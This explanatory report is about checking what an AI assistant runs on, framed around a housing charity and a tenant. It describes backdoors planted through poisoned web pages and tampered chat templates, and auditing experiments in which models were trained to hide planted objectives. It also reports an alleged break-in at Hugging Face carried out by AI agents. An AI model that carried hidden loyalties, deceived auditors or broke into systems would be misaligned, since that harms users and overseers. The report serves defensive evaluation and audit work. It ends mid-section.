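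The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, a fine-tuned chat model answered harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

This result is worrying because a landlords' lobby could easily publish 250 web pages, but it doesn't show that so few pages could teach a model to mislead tenants. Learning to write gibberish after a fixed phrase is much simpler than learning to give plausible bad advice to one company's tenants. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Their developers filter the text they collect, so an attacker can't be sure which pages will be used in training.

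Finding a backdoor in a finished model is much harder than planting one. If the phrase that triggers it is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^16 possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million per second would need more than 300 years to try them all. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant certain backdoors that no feasible test will detect. This doesn't mean such backdoors are common. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US officials fear hidden security backdoors in Chinese models, but that no solid evidence has established that they exist.

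### Testing Chinese models for slant

Testers have made more progress in measuring slant. On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Among other things, CAISI checked how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

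The underlying rates are less dramatic than the ratio. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The questions were about politics, so the charity can learn very little from these rates about how the model treats an eviction notice.

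CAISI also has a political role. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, claimed that "American AI dominates" when he announced the results. The test covered only one government's narratives, so it would have missed an American slant in the American models.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi matched about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese result was similar to that of an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since its first report, so the figures in the two reports are not comparable.

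CAISI's next two evaluations reported no results on slant. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in spring 2026, CAISI published results on capability and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards. In the earlier evaluations, Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as the older DeepSeek model and less censored in English. CAISI's evaluations therefore don't support the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion piece in favor of restrictions, that CAISI has found CCP alignment deepening with every new Chinese model.

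#### Swapping one country for another

The CEIAS article reports an experiment that looked for official Chinese messaging in AI models' answers about other countries. In April 2026 its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The subjects ranged from food to human rights, and some questions asked for the country's position on disputes where China has a well-known official view, such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far unnecessary material about China displaced discussion of the country asked about. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the Communist Party's leadership.

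The topic of the question triggered this behavior, whichever country it named. On sensitive topics such as political opposition and human rights, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. All four models often did so when asked about a country's policy on Taiwan or the South China Sea. Questions about food or geography got normal answers unless they concerned Taiwan. On the ten most sensitive topics, the four models' average rate was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. Testing GLM-5 only in English would have missed most of the problem, because its rate was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin.

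The author asked each model each question only once per language and used another AI model to score the answers. The questions went through OpenRouter, a gateway that can pass them to hosts that add their own system prompts, so some of the findings may not come from the weights. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It warns that the developer's own endpoint, or another company's, may give different results. The charity needs to test the endpoint it will use, but a test of downloaded weights can show whether a slant comes from training.

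Some slants appear where few testers would look. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive subject, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. This could be a backdoor triggered by "Tibet" or an accidental result of training the model to avoid the subject, and the test doesn't show which.

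#### Whether a slant survives further training

Many companies customize Chinese models or use their answers to train smaller ones. Albergotti reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was about China and the other was not. The DeepSeek model refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favorable to China, but the new model did not. CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship did not carry over.

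However, *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them. Both findings may be right, because CTGT used only DeepSeek's answers as training material, while a developer who adapts the original weights starts with everything already in them. If the charity's host offers a customized version of a Chinese model, test results for the original may not apply to it.

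### Auditing games

A tester looking for a hidden loyalty usually doesn't know whom the model serves or when the loyalty appears. To learn whether testers can succeed under these conditions, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things users would not want. In 2025, they asked four teams who did not know this objective to find it.

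Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They examined the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used a tool that breaks the model's internal calculations into patterns people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer would, and it failed. With only four teams, luck or skill may explain part of the difference. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the results don't show which helped more.

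Customers are in the fourth team's position. A later study, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), found that testing from outside exposed nothing unless the auditors already knew whom the model served, and little even then. Checking the training data worked better.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models. They gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a country. Many copies admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each copy and made ten guesses about its behavior. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

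The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits using only ordinary chat. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine or change a model's internal calculations did worse overall. They helped with some of the easier models, but one tool meant to make the suspect model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

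Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behavior. The best tool found the behavior in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, and most of that gain disappeared after stronger training not to confess.

These results seem to conflict with the 2025 game, where the teams with the weights won. But Marks's successful teams were people who could also search the training data, while the agent in AuditBench often neglected a tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output. A more capable agent might make better use of the weights. The outside tools also needed more access than the tenant has. She can't make the charity's assistant continue raw text, and many hosts of closed models don't let the charity do it either.

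A search that finds nothing should therefore reduce suspicion only a little. Suppose the charity puts the chance that a model has a hidden loyalty at 5%, and an audit would find such a loyalty 58% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.2%. If the audit uses ordinary chat, which has a 35.5% success rate, the chance falls to about 3.3%. These figures assume that real loyalties are as easy to find as the planted ones, which is optimistic if a skilled attacker has hidden them. AuditBench's success rates also don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model, because every model in the benchmark has something to find.

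### System cards

Most outsiders can't audit a model, so they read what its developer publishes. A system card is free and can be very informative, since the developer has the weights, the training data and records of how it trained the model, and can run every check available to an outsider and many more. But the developer also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model appeared about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished, it performed more like one released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test, so the gap doesn't mean that DeepSeek falsified anything. These tests measured ability, but a developer could choose its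 tests of slant in the same way. A developer can also publish no results at all, and CAISI notes that GLM-5.2's developer reported none on security or safeguards.

The charity can't assume that a well-known host has evaluated the models it offers. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Just Security, models that Microsoft does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and customers are responsible for evaluating the models' risks and safety.

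### Searching the training data

A few developers let outsiders examine what their models learned from. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. It also offers a tool that finds passages in that data with exactly the same wording as an OLMo answer. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus, a model whose training data others can reconstruct.

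With such a model, a researcher could collect every page that mentions Section 21, count how many came from landlords' organizations and how many from tenants' groups, and check how many describe the law as it stood before May 2026. This doesn't require guessing what the model might say, and it might reveal both a slant and its cause. The charity could not do this with a closed model, or with the many open-weight models whose developers keep their training data private.

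Finding deliberate poison is harder. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, which would be about one token in 36 million in a collection that large. Scanning the whole collection with an AI model at 10 cents per million tokens would cost $1.5 million. If the average document had 1,000 tokens and the model wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, people would have to search through 1.5 million false alarms to find the 250 poisoned documents. A researcher who knew what to look for, such as the name of a property company, could search the collection for much less money.

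A search can also miss poisoned training examples that it covers, because each one may look harmless by itself. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which such examples produced unwanted behavior.

### Proofs of training

Published data is useful only if the developer trained on it and on nothing else. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and commits to those copies, the training data and the order in which the data is used. An auditor later picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each from the copy saved at its start, and checks that it leads to the next saved copy.

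Suppose the developer divides its training run into 1,000 intervals and uses undeclared data in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 100 intervals has about a 65% chance of choosing at least one of the ten. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to repeat about 26% of the run. For a leading model, repeating that much would take a great many chips and probably cost millions of dollars. The developer also has to show the auditor its weights and data, which most companies guard closely.

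Large training runs aren't exactly repeatable, so the auditor has to accept small differences. A few undeclared documents in a long interval might change the weights too little to fail the check. The proof also establishes only which data the developer used. If the developer unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages and declared them with everything else, the proof would be valid even though the model still had the backdoor.

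### Testing whether the model favors landlords

The charity can't repeat anyone's training run, but it can test for the slant that matters most to its users. It could adapt the CEIAS design by varying who asks instead of the country. A housing lawyer would write 300 short cases with a clear answer under current English law, half of them in the landlord's favor. A tester would put each case to the bare model twice, changing only whether the tenant or the landlord is asking, since whether a notice is valid doesn't depend on who asks. Each question would include the relevant passage of the law, so that outdated knowledge doesn't look like bias. The lawyer would mark the 600 answers after someone else has removed the words that show who was asking. At two minutes each, marking would take 20 hours.

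Suppose the model answers both sides equally well in 268 cases. In the other 32, it gives only the landlord a correct answer 24 times and only the tenant a correct answer eight times. If it treated both sides equally, each of the 32 cases would be equally likely to favor either side, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 0.7% of the time. The charity would have good evidence that tenants get worse answers.

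This comparison doesn't detect a model that sides with landlords no matter who asks, so the lawyer should also count how many mistakes favor each side. If the model gets 40 cases wrong for both askers and 30 of those mistakes favor the landlord, chance is again a poor explanation. If the model is open-weight, the tester can download and run the weights to rule out a system prompt added by the host. The charity should repeat at least part of the test in the other languages its tenants use, because the Chinese models changed so much between English and Mandarin.

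The test could come out clean even if the model had a slant. If the 300 cases had produced ten disagreements in each direction, the charity would have measured a gap of zero, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The test could therefore miss a slant of two points, which would affect many people over a year of conversations. It also leaves out unclear cases, where a reasonable argument could most easily hide a lean toward landlords. A lawyer could include some, but other lawyers might disagree about the right answers.

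The test would almost certainly miss a loyalty to one company if all the landlords' names were invented. The charity could put the names of the 100 largest letting agents into a few dozen cases each and have another AI model do the first round of marking. That would give it some evidence about those 100 companies, but none about other companies or about a backdoor triggered by a reference code nobody has thought of. A model might also recognize 600 tidy legal puzzles as a test and answer them more carefully than it would answer a frightened tenant's message.

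If the test finds a slant, it won't show whether the slant came from the web, the raters or someone's deliberate choice. The charity can still switch to another model, or add clearer instructions and more of the law to its system prompt, and then ask the same 600 questions again.

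## What auditors and regulators can check for the user

The charity's 600 questions can expose a slant, but the records that might explain it belong to the developer and the host. Outside auditors can sometimes read those records if the company agrees, and regulators can sometimes demand them by law.

### What an auditor can see

Suppose the tenant complains that on September 14 the assistant told her that her notice was valid. She has only a screenshot. An auditor with access to every party's records could trace how the answer was produced. The charity's version history would show the system prompt in use that afternoon, who had last changed it and whether anyone had reviewed the change. The host's serving log would show which weights the machine had loaded, at what precision, and whether a filter had sent the question to another model. The developer's training records would show how much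 of the training data described the law as it stood before May 2026.

An auditor can also interview staff, who know things that nobody wrote down. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. The answers were still the company's own statements, but an auditor can compare them with the documents, and a false story is harder to keep consistent when several people have to tell it.

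Real audits recover much less than a complete trace. Each party can open only its own records, so the auditor in the example needs permission from three organizations. Privacy protections also limit what the auditor can see, since a host with zero data retention may have logged the model's version but not the tenant's question. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic withholds customer data even from the METR team that now works inside the company. METR therefore couldn't look up the tenant's conversation if she asked it to.

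Auditors also work from samples. If the charity changed its system prompt 40 times in a year and one change added an instruction not to mention the council, an auditor who read ten changes at random would have a 25% chance of finding it. Reading all 40 might take an afternoon, so a sensible auditor would do that, but nobody can read a host's millions of log entries.

### Four levels of assurance

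An "audit" can mean three weeks of sending questions to an endpoint or several years of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the company opens up | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
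| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an endpoint, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
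| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including data centers at short notice and logs that expose tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

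At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It reruns some of the company's tests and checks whether staff followed the written procedure before a release. It also uses statistical signatures, much like the endpoint tests that outsiders run, to confirm that the model it examined is the one customers get. This last check matters most to the tenant, because an AAL-1 report may describe a version of the model that she never uses. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation and several audit teams that work independently of one another.

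Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for any developer whose models are less than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow during 2027, but only with heavy investment in new methods.

By one very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. For a charity with 200 conversations a day, even a $300,000 audit would cost about $4 per conversation over a year. A developer can spread the cost over millions of users, which is one reason to audit developers instead.

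Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do such assessments and would get more work if companies followed the paper's advice. But the advice would also restrict these organizations. At AAL-3, for example, an auditor could not take payment from the company it audits.

The levels apply to developers, so even an AAL-4 report would not protect the tenant from a bad system prompt at the charity. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for checking one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. If the developer of the charity's model passed an audit and the charity therefore wrote "independently audited AI" on its website, it would encourage visitors to make this error.

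### What a certificate examines

A host is more likely to show the charity a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than an audit of this kind. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. The report always covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to 12 months.

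One typical control requires a second engineer to approve every change to the live software. The accountants might pick 25 changes and look for the approvals. This gives the charity useful evidence about carelessness and hinders a malicious insider. But the company writes the description of the system and the controls that the accountants test. If it made no commitment about the precision of its weights, the accountants have no reason to check whether it quantized them.

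ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. A certification body checks whether the organization has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and corrects problems it finds. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a check each year. If the charity held one, the tenant would know that the charity had a procedure for managing its assistant, but the September prompt could still contain the old law even if that procedure was sound.

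Neither document shows which model and prompt produced a particular answer. To find that out for her own answer, the tenant would need the log entry for her request or a signed report from the protected hardware, and a certificate contains neither.

### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers them. It can demand documents, require access to a model through an endpoint or to its source code, and either test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

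The English tenant is outside the EU, but she would still benefit if the Commission made a developer fix a model also sold in Britain. The Commission's powers over models don't give her a copy of the charity's system prompt, and a Commission test for dangerous abilities would not show whether the model answers questions about Section 21 correctly.

The UK's data protection regulator is more relevant to her problem. It can make the charity hand over information and submit to an audit of how it handles personal data. If the charity had promised to delete chats after 30 days but kept them for two years, the regulator could find this out from the charity's servers. It would not judge the quality of the housing advice.

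Public buyers can also demand information as a condition of a contract. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum telling US federal agencies what to require from companies that sell them language models. The standard requirements are an acceptable-use policy, a model or system card or something similar, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about system-level instructions, but the memorandum does not oblige every vendor to disclose its system prompt. The presidential order behind the memorandum lists the system prompt as one of several documents a vendor may use to show that its model meets the government's neutrality rules. Vendors disclose this information to the agency, which need not publish it.

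In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that ignored the pledge would not be breaking the law, and the accord gives users no right to see what an auditor finds.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that it would not volunteer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out, as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but the suit lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce such records. The process usually takes years,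 and it starts only after something has gone wrong.

### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV, the team has six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged documents. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing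 the hidden text.

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The evaluation work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage.

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, and Goodfire will study models' internal calculations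 during training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access but describes the pilot as much more restrictive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but these points come from the announcements by OpenAI and its assessors.

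*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which include an unusual rule about interviews. If an engineer told Apollo that the team skipped a safety test before a release, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

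Anthropic has come close to meeting its pledge with one evaluator. OpenAI has signed up more evaluators, but on terms that fall short of what Altman pledged. Thezvi takes a similar view of OpenAI, welcoming its choice of assessors but noting that it presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Neither company's announced tasks for its evaluators include checking what a business customer's assistant tells its users.

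### Whether an audit only moves the trust

A skeptic could say that the tenant has gained very little from this. Instead of the developer, she now relies on an auditor she knows even less about, and the auditor relies on the developer for access. By Szabo's method, the auditor is one more party to add to the inventory.

An auditor whose client pays the bill has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client, and they cite a benchmark used in other fields of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors might struggle to stay below that because so few companies build leading models. METR avoids the problem by relying on donations, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)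 reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment this autumn, except free use of Anthropic's models.

An unpaid auditor still depends on the company for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and they may not invite back one whose findings embarrass them. There is some evidence that this has not made METR lenient. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said publicly that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

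Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. ITPro reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, whom it will help to debug models and improve their alignment. This could make the models safer, but Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between assessing a company and consulting for it, because a firm that does both may end up assessing its own advice.

Redactions can also prevent readers from checking an auditor's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish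 accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. METR did list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

Findings also go out of date. Even a flawless audit of Claude Code in February 2026 would have been obsolete by the end of April, after the changes that made the tool worse. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to expire when any of them changes.

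How much auditors can check also depends on how long they have on site. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first gave them two days in its offices and eventually six. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as much less reliable than human researchers.

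#### The reply from financial auditing

Investors face the same problem as the tenant, because they can't inspect a company's books and the company pays the auditor. They use audits anyway. The usual defense of audits is that a dishonest company then has to deceive or corrupt an auditor who also has a reputation to lose.

That defense failed at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created the PCAOB, a body that inspects auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors.

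Supervision has not made financial audits dependable. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in almost half the audits it reviewed, though it picks many audits because they are riskier. The German payments company Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, after the accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years.

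Better evidence that the rules matter comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much who paid the auditors mattered by itself.

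Two California bills from 2025 show how a legislature can help or hinder auditing. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, let state-approved private bodies certify developers and gave certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. That defense would give a developer a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

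An audit therefore still leaves the user relying on someone, but the user is better off if the company can't choose the auditor, set the fee or hide the limits of the work. Current AI evaluations do best at disclosing those limits, since METR and Apollo are both allowed to report what the companies withheld from them. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

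#### Questions to ask about an audit report

- Did the auditor examine the operator, the host or the developer?
- Which model version and system prompt does the report cover, and on what dates?
- Did the auditor confirm that customers get the version it examined?
- What did the company refuse to show, and who chose the samples and the staff to interview?
- Who paid for the work, and who can end the auditor's access?
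- Could the company remove anything from the report, and does the report say where it did?
- Which changes would make the findings out of date, and who would tell the public?

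## Comparing three ways to deploy the same assistant

The charity would need fewer audit reports if it relied on fewer companies, and it has some choice in how many it relies on. It could send each question to a closed model at the developer's endpoint. It could rent a machine with a TEE and load an open-weight model onto it. Or it could buy a machine and run the open-weight model in its own office. Its website would look the same in every case, so the tenant could not tell which option the charity had chosen.

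Each cell of the table lists the parties the tenant relies on, then the best evidence the charity can get, then the best evidence the tenant can get.

| | Closed model at the developer's endpoint | Open-weight model on rented protected hardware | Open-weight model on the charity's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The charity, and the developer for anything it adds. Charity: its own prompt file and tests with and without the prompt. Tenant: the published prompt and a few probing questions. | The charity. Charity: its own prompt file and the same tests. Tenant: a signed report that covers the published prompt, if the charity offers one. | The charity. Charity: its own prompt file and the same tests. Tenant: the published prompt and a few probing questions. |
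| Identity of the model | The developer. Charity: the model name returned with each answer, and repeated tests for changes. Tenant: the charity's word. | The chip makers and whoever reviewed the software. Charity: a signed report that includes the weights' hash. Tenant: the same report, if her browser or app can check it. | The charity. Charity: the hash and signature of the files it loads. Tenant: a researcher's comparison with a downloaded copy. |
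| Training | The developer. Charity: its own matched questions and the system card. Tenant: other people's published tests. | The developer. Charity: matched questions, and the training data if it is public. Tenant: other people's tests of the same weights. | The developer. Charity and tenant: the same evidence as on rented hardware. |
| Machine | The developer and any cloud company it uses. Charity: audit reports. Tenant: the charity's word. | The chip makers, and the host for physical security. Charity: the signed report. Tenant: the same report, if her software can check it. | The charity and its technicians. Charity: direct inspection. Tenant: an outside security review, if the charity publishes one. |
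| Handling of conversations | The charity and the developer. Charity: the retention terms in its contract. Tenant: the charity's privacy notice and a request for her data. | The charity and whoever reviewed the software. Charity: reviewed code that keeps no copies, matched to the signed report. Tenant: the privacy notice and a request for her data. | The charity. Charity: its own logs and backups. Tenant: the privacy notice and a request for her data. |

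### What the charity can see and the tenant can't

A charity that runs the assistant on its own machine can inspect the disk, read the logs and disconnect the network cable. No outside host can swap the weights or keep a copy of the questions. The tenant benefits too, since fewer companies handle her eviction notice. But she still can't examine the computer that receives it, and the charity has more power over her, because it can now replace the weights as well as rewrite the system prompt.

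Rented protected hardware could do more for the tenant. Microsoft rents out a machine whose TEE covers both the virtual machine and the attached GPU. According to Microsoft's *Preview* (2023), the customer can request attestation, but here the customer is the charity. Unless the charity builds an app or web page that checks the attestation report for her, the tenant gets only the charity's statement that it checked.

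With open weights, outsiders can check the assistant even when the charity runs it on its own machine. If the charity publishes its system prompt, its pages on housing law and the exact version of its model, a researcher can download the same weights, build a copy of the assistant and compare its answers with those of the original, using the statistical tests that auditors use on endpoints. A match is evidence that the charity's assistant runs as published on the questions the researcher asked, but it can't show what happened in the tenant's own conversation.

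### Checking downloaded weights

All of the charity's advantages here depend on whether it has the right files. Google (2025) warns that attackers can tamper with models, which sometimes come with arbitrary code. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, adds that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. Several other parties may handle the files in between.

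The charity's technician can start by computing the hash of each downloaded file and comparing it with the hash the publisher lists. This catches a damaged download or a copy that someone altered on another site. It doesn't help if an intruder replaced both the file and the hash on the publisher's page.

A digital signature helps with that problem, because the intruder would also need the publisher's signing key or account. NVIDIA follows OpenSSF's standard for signing models by signing a list of every file's hash, so the technician can verify the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) together. IBM gives users a command that checks the signature on its Granite models and confirms that the signer was the IBM account they expected. The second check matters because anyone can sign a file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*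 describes a public log of signing events, where a publisher could notice a signature it never made.

Many charities would want a quantized copy that fits on cheap hardware, but developers usually release full-precision weights. Volunteers make most of the quantized versions, and the developer's signature doesn't cover those. The technician can avoid relying on a volunteer by verifying the original weights and then quantizing them on the charity's own computer.

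The file format also matters, because files in Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens them. A malicious file could take over the charity's server. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description of them, so the charity should choose it where it can. It should also refuse any model that needs extra code from the publisher's site, unless someone competent has read that code.

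#### The chat template

A model with safe weights still comes with a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the single text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the template without changing the weights. The attack used GGUF, a popular format that packs quantized weights and the template into one file, and added fewer than ten lines to the template. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, those lines put secret instructions ahead of the operator's system prompt.

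Across 18 models, the phrase cut the average accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15%. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent. A template could just as easily look for a letting agent's name and tell the model to call that agent's notices valid. The researchers also uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The site's security checks raised no warning in the scan they documented.

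The technician can extract the template from the download and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's original release, which makes an added condition easy to spot. Fogel and colleagues point out that companies often customize their templates, so this method would raise too many false alarms on a large scale, but a charity with one model can read each difference. The charity should also keep its serving software up to date, because a flaw disclosed in 2024 let a malicious template run code on the machine.

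#### What a match proves

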